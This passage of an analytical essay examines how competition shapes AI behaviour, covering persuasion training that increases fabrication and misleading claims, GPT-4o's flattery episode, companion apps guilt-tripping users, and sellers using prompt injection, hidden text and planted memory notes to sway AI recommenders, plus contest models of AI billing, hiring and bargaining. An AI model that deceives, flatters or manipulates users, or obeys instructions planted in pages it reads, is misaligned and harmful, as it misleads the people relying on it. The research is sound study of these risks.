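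| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
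| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception is Llama on social media, where disinformation fell by more than a quarter after text feedback even though the posts became more popular. Qwen's misrepresentation rate in sales rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, but its sales gain was less than a tenth of a point. So success and deception are less closely linked than the paper's title suggests.

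The changes in the sales results are also very small. Llama's 14% increase amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024, and Qwen's 57% increase to about five. El and Zou ran the checker three times. In two runs it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before training and after text feedback, so the entire increase comes from the third run.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence on sales. El and Zou repeated the training with buyers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after text feedback, and all three checks after training were higher than all three before it. Populist language rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou accept that the last two measures depend on how one describes the audience.

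The results also depend on how harm is defined. A message counts as disinformation if it contains numbers that aren't in the source, so this measure catches an invented death toll but misses a false claim without a number. The misrepresentation measure follows American consumer law. A pitch counts if it recommends or excuses an unfair or deceptive practice, which is an indirect test of whether the pitch is false. When humans checked 20 examples for each measure, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the sales pitches but only 16 of the posts checked for unsafe encouragement.

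### The headline figures

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback, where the sales gain was 5.9 points. The election figures come from different models, since the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's and the increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) are Qwen's. Only the social media figures all come from one run. The abstract published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still has the same pairings.

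Little criticism has been published. In comments on Language Log's post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, one reader mocked the "spurious precision" of the abstract, and another doubted that the estimates justified a decimal place. The repeated checks of Llama's sales pitches support their criticism.

Flagged pitches can explain only a small part of the extra sales, which is a larger problem for the idea of a bargain. Text feedback raised Llama's share of flagged pitches by 0.32 percentage points and its sales by 5.93 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. Most of it must come from pitches that the checker passed. Some of those may still mislead. For example, one trained model described a watch case as made of "high-quality materials" when the product description made no such claim.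 But on this evidence, a firm that filtered out the flagged pitches would keep nearly all of its extra sales.

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The significance test treats these choices as independent although each person made up to 25 of them, so the result is less certain than the published p-value implies. It still suggests that the persuasion works on people. With 49 products and a flag rate of 2.6%, the test would contain about one misleading pitch, which is too few to show whether misleading claims make people more or less likely to choose a product.

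### Whether two trained sellers are worse off

*Moloch's Bargain* measures what happens when one seller trains and the other doesn't. With Llama, the seller that trains alone gains. Identifying an equilibrium also requires knowing what happens after the rival has trained.

El and Zou come close to testing this when they match the two training methods against each other. In sales, the methods nearly tie, with text feedback winning 49.9% of choices for Qwen and 50.5% for Llama. A trained model's advantage over an untrained rival mostly disappears when the rival is also trained.

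Suppose 1,000 customers each buy from one of two sellers, and training a model costs a seller as much as it earns on 20 sales. If neither trains, each makes 500 sales. If only one trains, it makes 563 sales, worth 543 after the cost, and its rival makes 437. If both train, each makes about 500, worth 480 after the cost. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because each seller earns more by training whatever the other does, but when both train, each is worse off by the earnings from 20 sales than if neither had.

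But El and Zou's simulated buyers had to choose one of the two products. Real customers can buy neither, and better pitches may persuade people who would otherwise have bought nothing, in which case both sellers could gain from training. The experiment also leaves out refunds, complaints, prices and repeat business. It shows that a seller seeking an advantage may get a somewhat less honest model as a side effect, but it can't show that an industry would get stuck with such models or that the sellers would regret it.

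The harm could also fall on the vendor, which may object before the market reacts. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task but let them train the model for sales and social media.

### A harder test of persuasion training

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a related experiment, which used a different setting and was not a replication. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict, and was rewarded for how far the juror's belief moved. Because the evidence was fixed, a second model could identify anything the prosecutor invented.

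With an initially doubtful juror, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training also made the models more persuasive. Both moved the juror's estimated probability of conviction by 0.86, up from 0.49 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.37 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The tendency to fabricate carried over to tasks the models had never trained on, including one where a seller persuades a buyer to view a house.

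Some of this was lying and some was confusion. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, and the models got worse at recognizing their inventions as training went on. But models that learned to spot invented evidence almost perfectly still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving some models a list of forbidden tactics and training them on clean examples first. Both steps helped at first, but the models soon went back to the forbidden tactics, even when their written reasoning referred to the rules. A deployer that trains an assistant for sales and adds "be honest" to the prompt might therefore get a dishonest assistant without intending to.

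Penalizing the tactics during training worked better and cut their number by more than half, but the penalized models became only 26% to 27% more persuasive, compared with about 75% and 130% for the models trained without a penalty (calculated from the scores above). Starting from clean demonstrations by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced the tactics further and raised the gains to 31% and 48.5%.

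A competitor that showed restraint would give up that much, which is far more than the sales experiment implies. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A product pitch can improve in style without inventing anything, while a prosecutor with weak evidence and a doubtful juror has few honest ways to do better. Logical arguments also moved the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented evidence. So selling a good product may be fairly safe, and selling a poor one to a skeptical customer much less so. This fits the argument that inferior products are the ones that depend on deception.

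*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) similarly reports strategic deception among simulated agents in bargaining, and warns that it could appear in practice when firms train agents to maximize financial returns. None of these experiments has several firms retraining their agents in response to each other while customers decide whether to come back.

### Flattery, engagement and advertising in real products

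Deployed assistants show the same pull and some of the forces that work against it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

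Customers' short-term approval had therefore favored the worse configuration, and public ridicule led to its reversal. The correction came quickly because the flattery was obvious, and a milder version might have survived. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, and that people trusted the flattering answers more and were more willing to use the model again. If users prefer flattery and don't recognize it as a defect, a firm could lose them by removing it while competitors keep it.

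Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, show how a tactic can increase engagement but also hurt the firm that uses it. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye in 2025. In more than a third of the farewells, the app's reply used guilt, neediness or another tactic to keep the user talking. In experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They also made people more likely to say that they would leave the app or speak badly of it. A company that measures minutes of use will notice the extra engagement long before this damage.

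Advertising gives vendors another reason to care about something other than the user's interests. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Anthropic responded in February by promising to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads, and bought Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that interrupt personal advice with a sales pitch.

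Anthropic's campaign is a real case of a firm advertising restraint. It is compatible with the hidden-fee model because users can see whether an assistant shows ads, so Anthropic doesn't have to teach them about a hidden drawback to win them. Promising not to show ads also cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses and subscribers. It would be much harder to win customers by promising that an assistant's answers don't favor whoever pays, because a user who asks for the best broadband plan and gets the second-best one usually can't tell.

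## Manipulating the AI systems that recommend products

Some search companies and online shops run AI assistants that recommend products. A seller can get a better place in such an assistant's answers without paying the company, by changing the text the assistant reads. Competing sellers choose what to publish about their products, and many use their own AI assistants to write it. If they all write to sway the recommending assistant, its recommendations may become less valuable to all of them.

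### How an assistant chooses among sellers

When someone asks an AI search engine for a good camera, the system runs an ordinary web search and puts text from the top results into a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer that recommends some products and cites some pages. Shopping assistants do much the same with product descriptions. A seller therefore has to get its page into the top results and then do well when the model compares the pages.

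Sellers can manipulate the comparison because the model receives their texts together with the user's question and can't reliably tell instructions from information. It may follow instructions on a seller's page as if the user had written them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Because all the pages are in one prompt, one seller's text can also change how the model treats another seller's product.

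Many edits are harmless. A seller that adds missing specifications or explains its product more clearly also helps the buyer. Manipulation means trying to win the recommendation regardless of the product's merits, for example with text that only the model will detect. Google counts attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine as spam. It clarified in May 2026 that its existing rules covered them, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

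No sharp line separates legitimate optimization from manipulation. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr note in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) that models tend to favor text that closely matches the user's request. If a user asks for the best and cheapest phones, a model may favor a shop that claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false, and someone has to check the claim before calling it manipulation.

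### The dilemma in the 2024 tests

Nestaas and colleagues built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news stories, and asked two AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to choose among them. In one test, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras until the page for one of them used manipulation. Bing then recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, entirely because it recommended the other less often than before.

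Manipulation also made up for the lack of a known brand. Against real cameras from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% with it. The real cameras' rate was 57.9%. (Bing could recommend several products in one answer.)

In the test most relevant to equilibrium, researchers varied how many of four competing sellers used manipulation. A seller that was not yet manipulating could raise its recommendation rate by starting, however many others already had. Yet all four did worse when everyone manipulated than when nobody did, which makes this a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Part of the loss arose because Perplexity, when running on the model Claude 3 Opus, often recommended nothing after encountering several manipulative pages.

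A similar test with news tools was less bad for restrained competitors. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a neutral tool that drew on many outlets, but a single outlet could get its own tool picked instead by manipulating the tool's description. When several outlets did so, Claude went back to the neutral tool or picked none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool, and its choices gave outlets a reason to manipulate their descriptions at every stage. So whether restraint loses business depends partly on the model behind the assistant.

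The products in these tests didn't exist, and the search engines were told to look only at the researchers' own website, which real shoppers wouldn't do. The researchers partly addressed this by adding a footnote to their laboratory's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Both search engines repeated the claim in response to ordinary questions. The tests also date from early 2024, and vendors have since replaced the models and added defenses.

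The tests also measured recommendations, not sales. If a shopper who gets no recommendation buys one of the four cameras anyway, the sellers as a group lose only what they spent on manipulation. They lose more if the shopper gives up or buys from someone else. The experiment therefore demonstrates a dilemma over visibility. The same dilemma over profit is likely but untested. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, adds that the experiment shows sellers interfering with each other but doesn't establish an equilibrium on the real web.

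### Manipulation by real companies

Real companies have started to try this. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant a favorable note about themselves in an assistant's memory. The companies hid the instruction behind a button that offered to summarize a web page. They were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a computer security company. Microsoft traced the technique to free, ready-made tools that their makers advertised as a way to grow.

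Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors no longer worked when its researchers tried to reproduce them. The count shows that companies expect to gain by acting alone, but not that they do gain or that their rivals have done the same.

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested AI assistants by publishing a false article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, and that he had found companies influencing AI answers too. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to his report as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026). CleanTechnica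 notes that the topic was so obscure that no other source competed with his article. A camera seller faces hundreds of competing pages, so the same trick would probably work much less well.

### When rivals could hold back

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) examines when the threat of retaliation could deter sellers from manipulating an AI assistant. Two sellers of the same product share a market worth 1 in each round. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, the assistant's answers get worse, users trust them less, and the sellers split only a fraction β of the market's value.

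Each seller's expected profit per round is then:

| Choices | Profit |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1/2 |
| It manipulates alone | (1 + p)/2 − c |
| Only its rival manipulates | (1 − p)/2 |
| Both manipulate | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c |

The last line follows because the sellers split the market evenly on average, and when both succeed, which happens with probability p², a fraction 1 − β of the market disappears.

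Suppose that any manipulation leads both sellers to manipulate forever after. The broadband companies' formula for the discount factor δ then applies. The one-time gain from cheating is p/2 − c. That gain plus the loss in each later round comes to p/2 + (1 − β)p²/2, since the cost c cancels out. Dividing the first by the second gives Hu's condition:

δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²).

With p = 0.9, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4, each of two camera sellers earns 0.5 if neither manipulates the AI system, 0.9 if it alone does, 0.05 if only its rival does, and about 0.21 if both do. Restraint can last if δ is at least 0.8/1.386, or about 0.58.

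Two stable companies that check on each other every month easily exceed that threshold, but slow detection weakens restraint here too. In the earlier example, where the effective monthly δ was 0.942, a delay of about eight and a half months lowers δ to 0.6.

Other assumptions raise the threshold:

- If the wronged seller retaliates for only one round, the threshold is 1 − 2c/p, which is 0.89 here.
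- If a seller pays for manipulation once and can then repeat it for free, the threshold is 0.62. The ready-made tools that Microsoft found come close to this case.
- With four sellers it is about 0.81, because a seller that manipulates alone can take three rivals' customers instead of one's. (This is a corrected calculation. Hu's formula for many sellers credits each one with a winner's share even when its own attempt failed.)

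The real value of c is hard to estimate. Hu divides published computing costs of $15 to $450 per attack by a profit of $1,000 to $100,000 from the searches at stake, which gives a c between 0.00015 and 0.45. Cost deters no one at the low end of that range, but at the high end an attack that succeeds 90% of the time is barely profitable even if the rival never responds.

### Why a partial defense can backfire

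In Hu's model, a vendor can increase manipulation by making it succeed less often, because this defense also weakens retaliation. In the table, c stays at 0.05 and β at 0.4, and δ is 0.6. The later losses are the present value of everything a seller expects to lose from permanent retaliation.

| Success rate | One-time gain | Later losses | Can restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 | yes |
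| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 | no |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.12 | yes |

Cutting the success rate from 90% to 60% reduces the gain by a little over a third. It reduces the later losses by almost half, because the market is harmed only when both sellers succeed, which becomes much rarer. As a result, a seller that was afraid to start manipulating recommendations at a 90% success rate is willing to do so at 60%.

A cap on the success rate of manipulation can also have no effect. If sellers can choose how strong to make their manipulation at the same cost, the most profitable success rate in this example is about 56%, so a vendor that lowers the maximum from 100% to 60% leaves the sellers' preferred option available. The vendor would have to lower the maximum below about 38% before restraint among sellers could last.

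Raising the cost works much better here. If c rises from 0.05 to just under 0.056, restraint can last at every success rate. Hu recommends combining measures for this reason. For instance, a vendor could remove pages it catches using manipulation, so that a seller risks a penalty even when its manipulation fails.

The paradox does occur in the model, but only under a narrow range of conditions. In this example it disappears once δ is above about 0.62, because sellers can then sustain restraint at any success rate. Even at the success rate where manipulation is most tempting, it is worth 1.264 to a seller over time, compared with 1.25 for restraint. A vendor shouldn't hold back a good defense because of this effect, but it also shouldn't assume that a partial defense will help in proportion to its strength.

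Patient sellers would find it harder to resist a kind of manipulation that costs nothing and rarely works. With c at zero and a success rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.994, which most firms could not meet if rounds were monthly. Retaliation would not deter them, since it would succeed just as rarely. But each seller would lose only about 0.003% of the market's value per round, so this equilibrium is technically mutually destructive but does little harm.

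### When sellers can't see what rivals do

Hu's results assume that each seller learns after every round whether the other manipulated. Real sellers see their own ranking, their traffic and the assistant's answers, which vary even when the question stays the same. Hu calls this perfect visibility the best case for restraint and expects unclear signals to make restraint harder.

If rivals never find out, a seller manipulates whenever p/2 is greater than c. In the example, p/2 is 0.45 and c is 0.05, so both sellers manipulate, and each ends up with 0.21 instead of 0.5.

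Manipulation on a web page is easier to find than a line in a private prompt, because a rival can open the page and search it for hidden text. A seller can avoid this by putting the text on someone else's site. When Nestaas and colleagues tried this on Bing, it worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for text on the seller's own page. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page containing the text, which would have made the manipulation hard for a rival to trace.

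### Whether optimization pays once everyone does it

Honest improvements to a page can also turn into a race. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested edits such as clearer language, added statistics and a short summary at the top. It used about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, from Amazon products to news stories, and measured whether an edit led the model to cite a document earlier in its list of sources.

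The edits mostly didn't work. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best edit moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, while putting a product first in the list given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places. Ordinary search ranking still mattered far more for a seller choosing where to spend money, at least with these small models, which newer ones have since replaced.

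Puerto and colleagues then let more sellers use the two edits that had worked. The average gain shrank steadily and approached zero when all ten competing products had the edits. They contrast this zero-sum result with the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found. The results differ partly because Puerto's team measured rankings, while Nestaas's team measured recommendation rates. A product can move up a ranking only if another moves down, so a ranking can hardly show everyone losing. Recommendation rates can fall for all sellers at once, because the assistant may recommend none of their products.

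A race over rankings can still leave every seller slightly worse off, since each pays to rewrite its product pages and none gets ahead. That cost is the sellers' only loss, and it is low when an AI assistant does the rewriting. Buyers might even gain if the pages become clearer. The outcome meets the weak definition of a mutually destructive equilibrium, but it is much milder than a market where nobody trusts the recommendations.

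Firms can keep competing by using more sophisticated methods. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read the competing documents and choose a combination of edits for the document it was promoting. Their main score measures how much of the answer draws on a document, with extra weight for early sentences. With five documents and no edits, the average score was about 20. When only one document changed, single edits raised its score to at most 23.4 on the open model gpt-oss-120b, while the new method raised it to 32.6.

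Sourirajan and colleagues also ran tests in which up to four of the five documents were edited to compete with one another. Their method lost its advantage more slowly than the others they tested. A seller that falls behind therefore has a reason to adopt the better method, and its rivals then have a reason to match it. Candor didn't seem to hurt a document's ranking prospects, since adding a list of pros and cons raised its score slightly on gpt-oss-120b and by more than two points on Llama 3.3.

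## Assistants working against each other in claims, hiring, bargaining and trading

In some disputes, each side's AI assistant works against the other's. A hospital's assistant searches patients' records for diagnoses that raise the bill, and the insurer's assistant looks for reasons to pay less. Job applicants use AI to write applications, and employers use AI to screen them. The assistants mostly don't create the money or the jobs, so one side's gain is someone else's loss, and everyone bears the expense of competing.

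### The contest model

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980. Two firms compete for a prize worth V. They choose efforts x₁ and x₂, and a unit of effort costs c. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the first firm expects to earn

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c·x₁.

One more unit of effort raises its expected winnings by V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², and the firm keeps adding effort until this equals c. When both firms do this, each chooses

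x = V/(4c)

and spends V/4.

With a prize of 100, each firm spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. If neither spent anything and they split the prize, each would get 50. That isn't an equilibrium in a single round, because either firm could take the whole prize by spending almost nothing. In a repeated contest, the firms can sustain the even split if each threatens to spend 25 in every later round once the other breaks it, provided the discount factor is at least 50/75, or about 0.67.

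If AI halves c, the cost of a unit of effort, each firm still spends 25, because the amount it spends, V/4, doesn't depend on c. Each firm saves nothing but gets twice as much effort for the money. If that effort consists of letters and forms, somebody has to read twice as many.

The firms can also end up worse off than before they had AI. Suppose effort costs 1 per unit without an AI tool and 0.5 with it, and the tool itself costs 5. If only one firm buys it, both spend about 22 on effort, but the firm with the tool wins two-thirds of the time. The profits, after paying for the tool, are:

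| | Rival without tool | Rival with tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm without tool** | 25, 25 | 11, 39 |
| **Firm with tool** | 39, 11 | 20, 20 |

Buying the tool is a dominant strategy, so both firms buy it, and each makes a profit of 20 instead of the 25 it would make if neither did. If one firm gave up the tool alone, its profit would drop to 11.

Waste grows with the number of rivals. In the basic model, n firms together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten firms competing for a prize of 100 spend 90 in total and net 1 each. Spending also rises if small differences in effort matter more. If two firms' chances of winning depended on the squares of their efforts, each would spend 50, and together they would use up the whole prize.

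In the model, the prize is fixed and effort is useful only for winning it. But an appeal may get a patient a treatment that the insurer wrongly refused, and a fuller medical record may help the next doctor. Making such effort easier can then be an improvement, even if it also costs the other side money.

### Permission to treat

American insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorization. According to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, 37% of large health insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for prior authorization and 44% used it to decide claims. Doctors and hospitals also use AI, to write requests and appeals.

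The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a closed workshop of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and officials. It puts the cost of each round of a request at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider. If AI halved those costs, doubling the number of rounds would cancel the saving.

Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One provider complained, "Bots don’t get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." The institute concluded that AI may reduce one organization's costs but has not reduced the total cost of the system. The contest model predicts this, but the evidence is testimony from people in the industry, and nobody at the workshop supplied a count of messages before and after AI.

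Some of the extra effort is probably useful. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance program for older Americans, people appeal only 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so appeals of the other denials would succeed less often. But AI could still help patients who now give up on a valid claim.

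An insurer also has a reason to keep reviewing requests. The institute cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. Insurers and doctors may do better by sharing the rules earlier. In a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic, the health services company Optum checked requests for medicines against insurers' requirements at the start. By Optum's own figures, which come from a small part of the system, appeals fell by 88% and denials for missing information fell by 68%.

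### Hospital bills

Insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed amount per admission, and the amount is higher if the patient has complications. An AI tool can search laboratory results and doctors' notes for a secondary diagnosis that moves the patient into a higher-paying category, even though the treatment may not change.

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analyzed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it increased most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. They attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024 to hospitals coding more intensively without providing more care.

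Anemia after childbirth was the clearest case. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

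That audit is strong evidence of overbilling at one hospital system, but the evidence linking it to AI is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues infer the link from the timing and don't compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. The hospitals with fast growth also started well below the 7.9% rate elsewhere, so part of the rise could be catching up, although they ended far above the others. Since doctors often treat mild anemia with iron, a flat transfusion rate doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false.

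The insurers' estimates of the cost vary with what they count. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied" to more aggressive coding with AI. A September 2026 study by the association put the extra cost to its own plans at $942 million from 2023 to 2025, according to Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026). About 70% of that came from diagnoses that led to no change in care.

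Hospitals reject this account. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and blames insurers for forcing hospitals through burdensome appeals to get paid. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, contrasts the hospitals' complaint with the insurers' figures. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that the companies that sell the billing tools blame the payment system. These companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the payment rules do create the financial gains that both sides are fighting over.

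### Who pays for the fight over claims

Claims disputes were expensive before most of these tools arrived. The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) cites an estimate that providers spent $25.7 billion on them in 2023. If AI had made both sides worse off, hospitals and insurers would now each be earning less after paying for their tools, but the available figures don't show that.

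Hospitals that adopt AI seem to gain. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that one hospital system billed an average of $1,004 more per provider per month after it introduced an AI scribe, which turns a conversation with a patient into notes. Elsewhere, scribes saved each doctor only about two hours a year, so higher billing looks like a much better reason to buy one. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, expects AI to save it $400 million in 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026).

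Insurers pay more at first, but they can recover much of it by raising premiums. Patients who owe a percentage of the bill pay more directly. The Peterson Health Technology Institute expects both effects, so the workers and employers who fund the insurance bear much of the cost, though they have no AI tool of their own in the dispute. The two sides can enlarge the prize at other people's expense, so its size isn't really fixed here.

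Insurers' countermeasures also hurt hospitals and doctors that never used AI to raise their bills. Some insurers now use algorithms to reduce high bills automatically, and these providers may still face the cuts. The institute notes that they tend to be small, rural or independent. Their position resembles that of the firm in the table that earns 11 because only its rival has the tool. The cuts give them a reason to adopt AI too, even if they would have preferred that nobody did.

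### Job applications

Applicants for a job also compete for a fixed prize, and with AI, writing an application takes almost no effort. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that the job site LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, up more than 45% from the year before. A weak job market would also produce more applications, so AI can't explain the whole increase. Employers have to sort through all these applications, which gives them a reason to use AI for screening. Once screening takes little effort, an employer has less reason to discourage mass applications, which its competitors also receive.

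Applicants used to have to spend time writing a letter for a particular job, so a tailored letter suggested interest and perhaps ability. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), studied written proposals on the freelancing site Freelancer.com. Employers there paid a premium for workers with tailored proposals before language models became available, but not afterward. Galdin and Silbert then used an estimated model of the market to simulate hiring without this signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

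So good applicants lose, weaker ones gain, and employers find it harder to tell them apart. The result comes from a simulation of one freelancing site, where a short proposal probably matters more than it does for a permanent job.

AI can also make an application more informative. Before ChatGPT existed, Emma Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labor market. Help writing a résumé raised the chance of being hired by 8%, and employers seemed just as satisfied with the people they hired. But only some applicants had this help, and if it mostly let them move ahead of others, the gain would shrink once everyone had it.

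Employers can respond by asking for something harder to fake. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. An AI voice agent interviewed some of them instead of a human recruiter. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying for at least a month. Both employers and applicants gained, though applicants may learn to use their own AI in the interview.

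Applicants could enter a more wasteful race to use the same model as the employer. Jiannan Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models tend to favor résumés they wrote themselves. In their simulations, an applicant who used the employer's model was 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than an equally qualified person who wrote without AI. Applicants would then have to guess which model the employer uses, and the employer would learn nothing useful from a correct guess.

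### Bargaining agents

Agents that bargain for a buyer and a seller also compete over money, but a deal can benefit both sides. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without human help.

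Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and people exchanged their goods based on only one run. In that run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model.

People with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each in the mixed runs than people with Haiku. Opus agents also got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

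The people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

These price effects could create a dilemma over which model to buy. Suppose the effects add up when both sides upgrade, and the stronger model costs each side $1 more per deal. Before that cost, a seller that upgrades alone gains $1.68, and a buyer that upgrades alone gains $1.45. If both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents, so after paying for the model, the seller is 77 cents worse off and the buyer $1.23 worse off than if neither had upgraded. Yet each side is still better off upgrading, whatever the other does.

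Better agents might also find more good trades, which would make the upgrade worthwhile for everyone. The two extra deals per person may reflect this, but the Opus agents could have made some of those deals at the expense of Haiku agents.

Aggressive instructions made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. If this holds more widely, deployers have less reason to write ruthless prompts than to pay for better models. However, the participants were trading with coworkers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model that performed better.

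Prompts did matter in another experiment. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in 2025 in which entrants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. The entrants were trying to win, whereas Anthropic's employees described their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. Firms that negotiate for a living will probably behave more like the entrants.

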